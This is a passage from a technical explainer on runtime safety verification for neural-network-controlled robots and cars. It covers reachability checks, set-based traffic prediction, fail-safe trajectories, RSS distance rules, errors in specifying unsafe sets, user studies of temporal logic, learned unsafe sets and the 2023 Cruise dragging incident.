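A run-time check can also compute the network's reachable set from the current state. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Case Study: Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System*, tried this early on with a simulated Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.22 m/s. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on 100 demonstrations of a left turn in a space without obstacles, then put obstacles of random size in the robot's way.

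The robot locates each obstacle with its lidar and treats that location as the unsafe set U. Every 0.2 s, the reachability tool POLAR-Express computes a set that contains every state the robot could reach under the network's control over the next few steps. If this set overlaps U, a backup controller takes over and drives the robot around the obstacle. The network resumes control once its own reachable set no longer overlaps U.

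Increasing the lookahead from 10 to 30 steps raised the backup controller's time in charge from 21 s (27 percent of the run) to 29 s (32 percent), partly because the over-approximation had more steps in which to grow. More precise enclosures took longer to compute, and only those built from polynomials of degree three or less met the 0.2 s deadline on a laptop.

The switching worked in the reported runs with one and with several obstacles, but this isn't a safety proof, because Yang and colleagues assume that the backup controller is safe. The tool checks where the network would take the robot, but not whether the backup controller can still avoid the obstacle when it takes over.

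### Where could the other car be in three seconds?

The Turtlebot's obstacles stood still. For moving obstacles, Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, compute the growing set U(t) of places that a car, cyclist or pedestrian could occupy. Without rules, the calculation needs only a bound on acceleration. If a road user can accelerate at up to a in any direction, its position after t seconds lies in a disc of radius

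½ × a × t²

around the point it would have reached at constant velocity. They also cap the speed of motor vehicles at 70 m/s, which is too high to matter here.

The table shows where the centre of a car could be if the car drives at 10 m/s and can accelerate or brake at 8 m/s², their default value. The last column adds three of their constraints: the car does not reverse, it exceeds a 50 km/h speed limit by no more than 20 percent, and its engine delivers less acceleration above 7 m/s.

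| Time (s) | Radius of disc (m) | Area of disc (m²) | Distance ahead, physics only (m) | Distance ahead, with constraints (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50 | 6 to 14 | 6 to 12 |
| 2 | 16 | 804 | 4 to 36 | 6 to 28 |
| 3 | 36 | 4,072 | −6 to 66 | 6 to 45 |

Doubling the time multiplies the area by 16. The sideways growth causes the most trouble, because the car could shift by the width of a 3.5 m lane in 0.94 s. Koschi (2021) notes in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants and its Applications to Safe Motion Planning* that a car could then not safely pass an oncoming car on a two-lane road. Traffic rules remove most of this region. Koschi and Althoff assume that vehicles stay on the road, keep out of lanes meant for oncoming traffic, respect the right of way and don't cut in too closely. Each rule only excludes physically possible behaviour, so leaving one out makes the region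 larger but never unsound.

When the sensors detect a road user violating one of these assumptions, the program relaxes it for that road user. During four drives on a 17 km route near Munich, the program raised the acceleration limit for 0.03 percent of motor vehicles and the limit of 1 m/s² for 6.9 percent of pedestrians. For 31 percent of cyclists, it dropped the assumption that they stay on their part of the road. According to Koschi and Althoff, most violations came from measurement error or gaps in the map.

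The test car's field of view reached 100 m lengthwise and 60 m sideways. To account for traffic outside this area or hidden behind other vehicles, the program places phantom road users at the edges of the visible area that can move at any permitted speed. In a simulated crossing with a sensor range of 33 m, it added three phantom vehicles, two phantom cyclists and 24 stationary phantom obstacles.

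Predicting the next 2 s took 9.9 ms on average, but the time grows with the number of road users. Gruber and Althoff point out that a busy urban junction can have more than 100 road users, and that leaving some out to save time makes the car less safe.

### Keeping a way out

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, use this prediction in a safety layer that checks every plan before the car drives it. They aim for "legal safety", which means that the car never collides with a road user who obeys the traffic rules. The planner may contain neural networks, and the layer makes no assumptions about how it works. Koschi's dissertation reprints the full study, which describes this cycle:

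1. The planner proposes an intended trajectory, usually several seconds long.
2. The layer predicts the regions that other road users could legally occupy.
3. It keeps only a short first part of the proposal and adds a fail-safe trajectory, which brings the car to a standstill in a safe place, such as the rightmost lane well away from a junction.
4. If the combined trajectory avoids all the predicted regions, the car may start on it. If not, or if the calculation takes too long, the car continues on the last trajectory that passed.

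The proof is by induction. The car starts parked in a safe place. Whenever a new trajectory passes the check, the car has a safe route to a standstill. When none passes, the old route is still safe, because its check covered every legal move the others could have made since. The layer verifies the fallback before the car needs it, which closes the gap in the Turtlebot study. The check also has to reach only as far as the next standstill, which limits how much the predicted regions grow.

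The researchers recorded traffic from a BMW and ran the method on the recordings afterwards. Each cycle took 177 ms on average, and a new cycle started every 0.6 s. In one recording, a pedestrian looking at his phone walks into the road. The layer rejects three plans in a row, and the car slows down along the fail-safe trajectory computed before he stepped out.

The experiments also included a planner that ignores all other traffic, to imitate a learning system that has not yet learned to avoid collisions. The layer prevented every collision, though the car had to brake at up to 6 m/s² in the left-turn scenario. In the pedestrian scenario, this planner averaged 6.36 m/s, slightly above the 6.09 m/s of a planner that tries to avoid others.

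The results come from recorded traffic, in which drivers can't react to the car's decisions, so they don't show how traffic would respond to its braking. The guarantee also doesn't cover people who break the rules. The pedestrian case worked because the researchers had relaxed the rule against jaywalking for this man in advance, and they warn that leaving such behaviour out of the prediction could lead to a fatal accident. The layer also needs data on every relevant road user, with a bound on each measurement error.

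Koschi and Althoff used a similar check to control a real car, but in a car park at 2 m/s. The planned path did not account for pedestrians. When one blocked the way, the car could not verify a new manoeuvre, so it stopped by following the previous one. It drove on after the person left.

### Rules for keeping a distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) replaces the predicted regions with rules about safe distances and about how to respond when a distance becomes too short. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed it at the company Mobileye as a minimum standard for every self-driving car. For a car that follows another, the required gap is

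gap ≥ v × ρ + ½ × c × ρ² + (v + c × ρ)² / (2 × b) − u² / (2 × m).

Here v is the follower's speed and u is the lead car's. The rule assumes that the lead car brakes suddenly, at no more than m. The follower may accelerate at up to c during its response time ρ, and then brakes at b or more.

If both cars drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 1 s, c = 2, b = 4 and m = 8 m/s², the required gap is 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. Checking this formula takes far less computation than predicting regions. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, explains that the approach is more about breaking safety down into checkable conditions than about how to drive, and that a theorem rules out collisions for those who comply with the conditions.

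Such a theorem needs rules in a precise logical form. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that the original proposal describes the cars' motion with equations but does not state its rules in formal logic, so nobody can derive their consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) answers part of this objection by proving in the theorem prover KeYmaera X that the rules prevent collisions, but the proof covers only motion along the lane.

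Pek, Manzinger and colleagues argue that a car can respond exactly as RSS prescribes and still cause an accident, because other drivers may not behave as RSS assumes. If the lead car in the example above brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, then in the worst case the follower needs a gap of 61.5 m and hits the lead car at 6.3 m/s. Set-based prediction covers more kinds of behaviour than a distance rule does, but it can also fail when others exceed its assumed limits, such as the maximum braking of 8 m/s² in Koschi and Althoff's default.

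### Obstacles that appear too late

If the braking car is travelling at 10 m/s and a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 8 m ahead, B is already 2 when the car first detects her. The filter's formula requires braking at 6 m/s², which is more than the car can deliver, and even with immediate full braking it hits her at 4.5 m/s. The car was in the inevitable collision set before any sensor could have detected her. This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies only if B is at most 0 when the obstacle appears.

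The remedy is to drive more slowly where the view is short. If the car can see r metres ahead and takes ρ seconds to react, it can stop for a stationary obstacle anywhere beyond its view if

v × ρ + v² / (2a) ≤ r.

With 8 m of visibility and a reaction time of half a second, this limits the braking car to 6.8 m/s. A stationary phantom at the edge of the view imposes the same limit. The highest speed limit on Koschi and Althoff's route was 27.8 m/s. A car that reacts after 1 s and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 76 m to stop from that speed, so 100 m of visibility is enough for a stationary obstacle.

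### Constraints that exclude each other

Two conditions can each be reasonable but together leave the filter with no permitted input. Suppose one condition requires braking of at least 3 m/s² for an obstacle 14 m ahead, and another limits braking to 2 m/s² to protect the car from a close follower. No acceleration satisfies both. Each condition may have a correct proof that the car can always meet it, but each proof covers only its own condition. The inevitable collision set of two obstacles together can be larger than the union of their separate sets, because the maneuvers that avoid one obstacle may hit the other.

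An engineer can compute one function B for both obstacles together, which guarantees a permitted input wherever B is at most 0. This requires knowing in advance which combinations of obstacles can occur, and each additional obstacle adds variables. Otherwise, someone has to decide which condition to relax, and the machine loses the guarantee that condition provided. In the example, the car may brake at 3 m/s² because traffic rules require the driver behind to keep enough distance for an emergency stop.

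Online verification reduces the problem by checking each fail-safe trajectory against all the predicted regions at once, but it can still fail to find a new safe trajectory. On one of Koschi and Althoff's drives, the program had no information that the test car had the right of way. It predicted that an oncoming vehicle might cross the car's lane, and the planner found no safe trajectory. The car can then continue on its last verified trajectory, but this is safe only while other road users behave as the earlier prediction allowed. If a collision has become inevitable, Koschi and Althoff recommend switching to a mode that reduces the severity of the impact.

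## Who decides what counts as unsafe, and what if the set is wrong?

Every guarantee so far, including those computed during the drive, refers to an unsafe set U that somebody chose. Aviation authorities defined the near mid-air collision (NMAC), benchmark designers placed the robot's obstacle, and Mobileye proposed its own distance rules as a standard for all self-driving cars. If U is wrong, a proof can be sound and still not show that the controller is safe. No verifier can detect the mistake, because U is the only description of danger it is given. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, quote the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements rather than to implementation errors.

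### Three ways to get the set wrong

Designers can leave out a hazard, draw its region too small or draw it too large.

Suppose the floor plan for the robot omits a stairwell. On the quarter-circle path from the section on specifications, the robot is at (0.34, 1.39) after 5 s. If the stairwell is at that point, the robot falls in, even though the path satisfies the formula with a robustness of 0.121. A safety filter built on the same unsafe set U would not intervene. Tighter enclosures or a longer horizon would not help either, because the proof is already complete for this U.

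If the region is too small, a strip around the real obstacle is unprotected, but a margin can help. The robot's path has a robustness of 0.121, so it would still miss the square if every side were up to 0.121 further out than specified. If all four sides were 0.15 further out, the robot would hit the corner. In a reachability proof, the smallest distance between the reachable set and U provides this margin. But a margin only protects against errors in the size or position of a hazard that is already in the specification.

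If the unsafe set U is too large, the proof remains valid, as with the enlarged obstacles in the section on specifications. But a verifier may reject a safe controller, and its counterexample may be harmless, as with the follower 50 m behind the lead car in the cruise-control benchmark. In a safety filter, an oversized U makes a car brake unnecessarily, which endangers the driver behind. If U blocks the only passage to the goal, no controller can complete the task.

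| Error in U | What "verified" means | What "falsified" means | Effect on the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard missing | Nothing about that hazard | A real violation | May enter the hazard without warning |
| Region too small | Nothing about the missing strip | A real violation | May pass too close |
| Region too large | Safety from the real hazard too | Possibly a false alarm | Detours, needless braking or no route at all |

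A single U can contain all three errors, so enlarging the regions on the list is no substitute for checking the list.

### Can people tell whether a specification is right?

The obvious way to check a specification is to have people read it. Many papers on temporal logic claim that its formulas are easy for humans to interpret. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) looked at 25 papers that make such claims, found that none had tested them on anyone other than its own authors, and then ran a test themselves.

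The 62 participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification in signal temporal logic for the blue team's moves. They judged whether every plan that satisfies the specification wins the game, and could answer "valid", "invalid because no plan can satisfy it" or "invalid because blue can still lose". An engineer makes the same judgement about U when asking whether a machine that obeys the specification could still come to harm.

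Each participant judged 30 cases and got 13.6 right on average, or 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who always answered "valid" could have expected to get 50 percent right. Participants usually answered "valid", even for specifications that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

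Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who had it were very confident in their answers, and equally so whether they were right or wrong.

Hurley and colleagues tried to improve these results by having people work through examples. Their 55 participants judged ten specifications each in a similar game, this time with only two possible answers, "valid" and "invalid". One group just answered. The others first drew routes that satisfied the specification, either three winning routes before answering "valid" or one losing route before answering "invalid". Some of those who drew routes received automatic feedback when a route broke the specification.

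Overall accuracy was 65 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The group that simply answered scored 62 percent, those who drew routes without feedback 66 percent, and those who drew routes with feedback 67 percent. These differences were not significant, although drawing the routes roughly doubled the time people took. These figures exclude eight participants who gave up. Unlike the first study, this one found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid specifications, so the tendency to answer "valid" may depend on the task.

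The drawn routes suggest why the exercise did not help. When a specification was invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with routes that satisfied it. These participants understood the formula well enough to draw three winning routes, but they overlooked a losing route that the formula also allowed. Three winning routes do not prove that every allowed route wins, just as three collision-free simulations do not prove that a controller is safe. One participant had a better approach and imagined a "suicidal" robot that was trying to get caught.

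Both studies used an artificial game, and most participants were new to formal logic, so the percentages do not carry over to professional engineers. But training does not remove the problem. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022), a study of students and researchers who knew linear temporal logic, documents common misconceptions about the logic's operators. It points out that a tool will check a property as written, even if the person who wrote it misunderstood it. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from that study and found that participants were better at judging one given run than the capture-the-flag players had been at judging all possible plans. Runs that broke the formula were again harder to recognise.

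Software can help by showing people what a formula permits. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which translates dangerous driving scenarios from an international standard into signal temporal logic, describes a debugger that does this. The user writes a formula, looks at its meaning and at plotted examples, and revises it if they differ from what the user intended. The researchers needed the tool to get their own formulas right, even though they knew logic well. Hurley and colleagues suggest generating trajectories that satisfy the formula with almost no robustness, since the formula and the intention are most likely to differ in these borderline cases.

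Another approach doesn't require the user to work with formulas. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a program learns the specification from runs that the user labels as acceptable or not. For a delivery robot, the user accepts "pick up, then deliver" and rejects a run in which both happen in the same step. These labels fit the rule "pick up before delivering", but they also fit "never do both at once". The user's label for a run in which the robot delivers without having picked anything up would show which of the two rules the user means. In the published example, a simulated teacher supplies the labels and never makes the kind of mistakes that people made in the studies above.

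### A benchmark whose text and results disagree

Experts can also leave it unclear what should be proved. In the 2026 competition, the attitude-control benchmark requires a rotating body to stay out of a small unsafe set for 3 s. Sasaki and colleagues then write that they want to show the specification does not hold. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach are all listed as verifying the specification, in 3 to 7 s. If Sasaki and colleagues' sentence were meant literally, these results would be failures. Since the three tools use different methods and agree, the sentence is probably a slip.

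The fourth tool, immrax, does not resolve the question because its results table and text disagree. The competition report's closing discussion lists attitude control as a case where immrax's continuous feedback affected the outcome, which is consistent with the table but not the text.

The description of VerticalCAS also gives the advised climb and descent rates in the wrong unit, as 1,500 ft/s, which is faster than sound, instead of 1,500 ft/min. In the benchmark, the pilot stops accelerating once the aircraft reaches the advised rate. A tool that used ft/s would have the pilot accelerate for all ten seconds, because the aircraft would never exceed about 90 ft/s. The verdicts would probably not change, since the vertical gap is smallest in the first few seconds.

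Sasaki and colleagues mention that competitors currently receive the specifications as a plain text file, and propose a standard format that software can read. This would ensure that every tool checks the same specifications, but it would not reveal a hazard missing from them.

### Learning the unsafe set from safe behaviour

Some hazards are easier to avoid than to define. An experienced driver can cross rough terrain without tipping over but could not write down the set of slopes, speeds and surfaces that would overturn the vehicle. Inverse constraint learning is an attempt to infer such a set from demonstrations, assuming that the expert is pursuing a known goal. If a quicker route exists and the expert never takes it, the inference is that some constraint forbids it.

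Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2020) divided the state space into cells and inferred from the demonstrations whether each was safe. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider this impractical for systems with many state variables. They study a more recent method, which works as follows:

1. Train a controller to pursue the goal without any constraint.
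2. Train a classifier to distinguish the states this controller visits from those in the demonstrations.
3. Forbid the states that only the controller visits, retrain it under this constraint, and repeat.

One might expect the result to be U. Qadri and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, it is the inevitable collision set, which they call the backward reachable tube. The best possible classifier gives each state s the score

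c(s) = log(how often the controller visits s / how often the expert visits s).

The score is infinite for every state the expert never visits. An expert who never fails never enters a state from which failure is certain, so all such states get an infinite score, not just the ones in U. If the expert visits every other state at least occasionally, only the states from which failure is certain get an infinite score.

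For example, no safe demonstration includes the braking car 9 m from the wall at 10 m/s, because it can no longer stop in time. The method therefore forbids that state, even though the car has not hit anything.

The researchers tested this on a simulated car driving around a round obstacle. They used trained controllers as experts and collected about 200 demonstrations for each of two versions of the car, one more agile than the other. The learned sets resembled the inevitable collision sets that they computed on a grid, and the less agile car's set was larger. The errors came from parts of the state space with few demonstrations. This is a serious weakness in practice, because the method may label a harmless lawn unsafe if no demonstrator ever crosses it. The learned set may also omit a stairwell if no goal leads past it, since neither the expert nor the controller goes there.

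The result also matters when engineers transfer a learned set to another machine. Suppose the demonstrations come from a car that brakes at 5 m/s². A car that brakes at 8 m/s² can stop from 10 m/s in 6.25 m, so the learned set, which requires 10 m at that speed, is safe but too cautious for it.

For a car that brakes at only 4 m/s², the outcome depends on how the engineers use the learned set. If they assume it contains every state from which this car can't avoid a collision, it is as dangerous as the barrier certificate for 5 m/s² was on the wet road. If they treat it as U and compute a new inevitable collision set for the weaker brakes, the result is correct. Qadri and colleagues expect this second approach to be too cautious as well, but that contradicts their own assumption that the less agile car's inevitable collision set contains the learned set. Any strategy that keeps this car out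 of its own inevitable collision set also keeps it out of the learned set, so avoiding the learned set adds no further restriction.

One proposal for recovering U itself is to learn a set for each of several machines and take the states that all the sets share. If two machines can brake at 5 and 8 m/s², the shared states are the set for the machine with better brakes, which at 10 m/s still extends 6.25 m from the wall. The method can therefore get no closer to U than the set for the most agile machine.

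### Hazards that are visible but hard to define

If a robot arm lifts an open bag of sweets by the wrong end, anyone can see from a photograph that the sweets have spilled, but it is impractical to write the unsafe set U as a condition on the position of every sweet. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) learn U from labelled images instead.

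They first train a world model, here a network that compresses each camera image into a list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts how z changes with each action. They then train a classifier whose score m(z) is negative for images that show a failure and positive for the others. The learned unsafe set is

U = {z : m(z) < 0}.

They then compute the Hamilton-Jacobi value function J, introduced in the section on barrier certificates, using m(z) instead of the distance from U and the world model's predictions instead of the equations of motion. A negative J means that, according to the model, a spill is unavoidable, even if the image does not show one yet. When J approaches zero, a filter replaces the planned action with the one that keeps J highest. In one experiment, z consists of 544 numbers, too many to compute J on a grid, so they approximate it with reinforcement learning.

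Nakamura and colleagues report that the filter reduced safety failures by 63.6 percent compared with a controller trained by imitation. The learned monitor scored 0.984 on a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. On a real robot arm, one filter corrected a human operator who would otherwise have spilled sweets from a bag, and it still worked with bags of other colours and against other backgrounds. These are good results for a hazard that nobody can define by hand, but the filter does not guarantee safety, since more than a third of the failures remained.

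People can also state hazards in words. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that lets a user tell a robot what to avoid, such as an expensive rug. A vision-language model locates the object, and the system adds it to U and updates the safety controller while the robot runs. This lets the person who lives with the robot decide what counts as unsafe, but the guarantee then depends on whether the model has located the right object and captured its full extent.

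### What can one prove about a learned unsafe set?

Let C be the set that the classifier marks as unsafe and V the set of real failures. The machine is safe if it never enters C and C contains all of V.

The first claim could in principle be proved. The classifier is a network, so a verifier can include it in the loop and bound its score along with everything else, as researchers did with image generators. Nakamura and colleagues do not attempt this. They note that even an exact solution would give an assurance only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier, and their J is an approximation.

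The second claim has no proof, because V has no mathematical definition, which is also why the classifier is needed. The claim can only be supported statistically. With conformal prediction, described in the section on cameras, an engineer can set the threshold so that the classifier flags the next failure image with a probability of at least 99 percent, provided that this image comes from the same conditions as the recorded failures. With a stricter threshold, the classifier also flags more harmless images.

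Running the filter prevents many of the failures that the classifier recognises, so the remaining failures are disproportionately ones it misses, and the 99 percent figure no longer applies to them. The engineer therefore has to keep collecting failures after deployment and test the classifier on those.

### A pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles order that suspended Cruise's permits later that month, the driverless car braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 ft at up to 7 mph.

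Cruise explained the second movement in a recall report for 950 cars, which it filed with the US road safety regulator in November 2023. The collision detection software had misclassified the impact as a collision from the side, so it made the car leave the traffic lane when the car should have stayed where it was.

A specification that only forbids hitting obstacles would not have covered this, because the car is already in U at the first contact and a proof of avoidance guarantees nothing about what happens next. Pulling over to a safe place is a normal way to end a dangerous situation, much as the fail-safe trajectories in the previous section do, but here it became the hazard because of what had happened a moment earlier.

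One extra state variable is enough to express the missing rule. Let c switch from 0 to 1 when the car comes to rest after a collision, and back to 0 when a person has confirmed that nobody is underneath. The additional unsafe set is

{c = 1 and v > 0}.

To obey this rule, the car only has to detect that it has hit something, which the Cruise car did. It does not have to recognise a person beneath it, which is difficult for outward-facing sensors. But the rule is too strict in other situations. If another vehicle pushed the car onto a railway crossing, the car would have to stay on the tracks. Someone has to decide which exceptions to allow, and each exception depends on the car classifying its situation correctly, which the Cruise car failed to do in San Francisco.

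### How much harm can a formula cover?

Researchers in formal verification have long regarded specification as a bottleneck. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2022), in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, list it among five main challenges. Nobody can write a formula over pixels that is true exactly when an image contains a pedestrian. They propose specifying the whole system instead of the network. For a car with automatic braking, "keep a minimum distance from every obstacle" is easy to formalise, and engineers can then derive requirements for the car's image classifier.

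Seshia also co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, in which Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) extend the approach to AI systems in general. They propose combining a world model, a safety specification and a verifier that produces a proof others can check. The best argument for this is that any developer who calls a system safe already relies on some idea of harm and some model of the world, and writing them down lets others find the mistakes. Manganaris and colleagues similarly call the phrase "as desired" ambiguous and describe a formal model as the first step towards removing that ambiguity. A specification can also be useful without covering every harm. The NMAC zone leaves out engine failure and bad weather, but keeping aircraft out of it still prevents collisions.

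In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs are about symbols, so their conclusions apply to the physical world only as far as the model matches it. He argues that the models needed for the most worrying threats from AI, such as harm that works through human biology or society, are far out of reach.

Some objections to writing harm as a set of states have technical answers. If harm depends on what happened before, the engineer can add a variable that records it, as with c above. If harm is a matter of degree, the specification can limit a probability. Disagreement about what counts as harm has no technical answer. Whether a household robot may throw away an old letter depends on whose letter it is and what it means to them. When people disagree about such cases, there is no real set V for U to match, and writing the specification means deciding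 whose judgement counts.

In the user studies, people often failed to find mistakes in written specifications, which weakens the case for formal specifications. But the studies do not show that an unwritten specification would be easier to check, and software can search a formula for borderline cases. The proofs for neural network controllers described so far all concern quantities such as distance, angle and speed. People can measure these and largely agree on which values are dangerous. When a machine has a narrow task, people gradually learn from accident reports what is missing from the list of hazards. For a general-purpose system, that list has no obvious end, and the first accident may be so serious that correcting the list afterward is too late.
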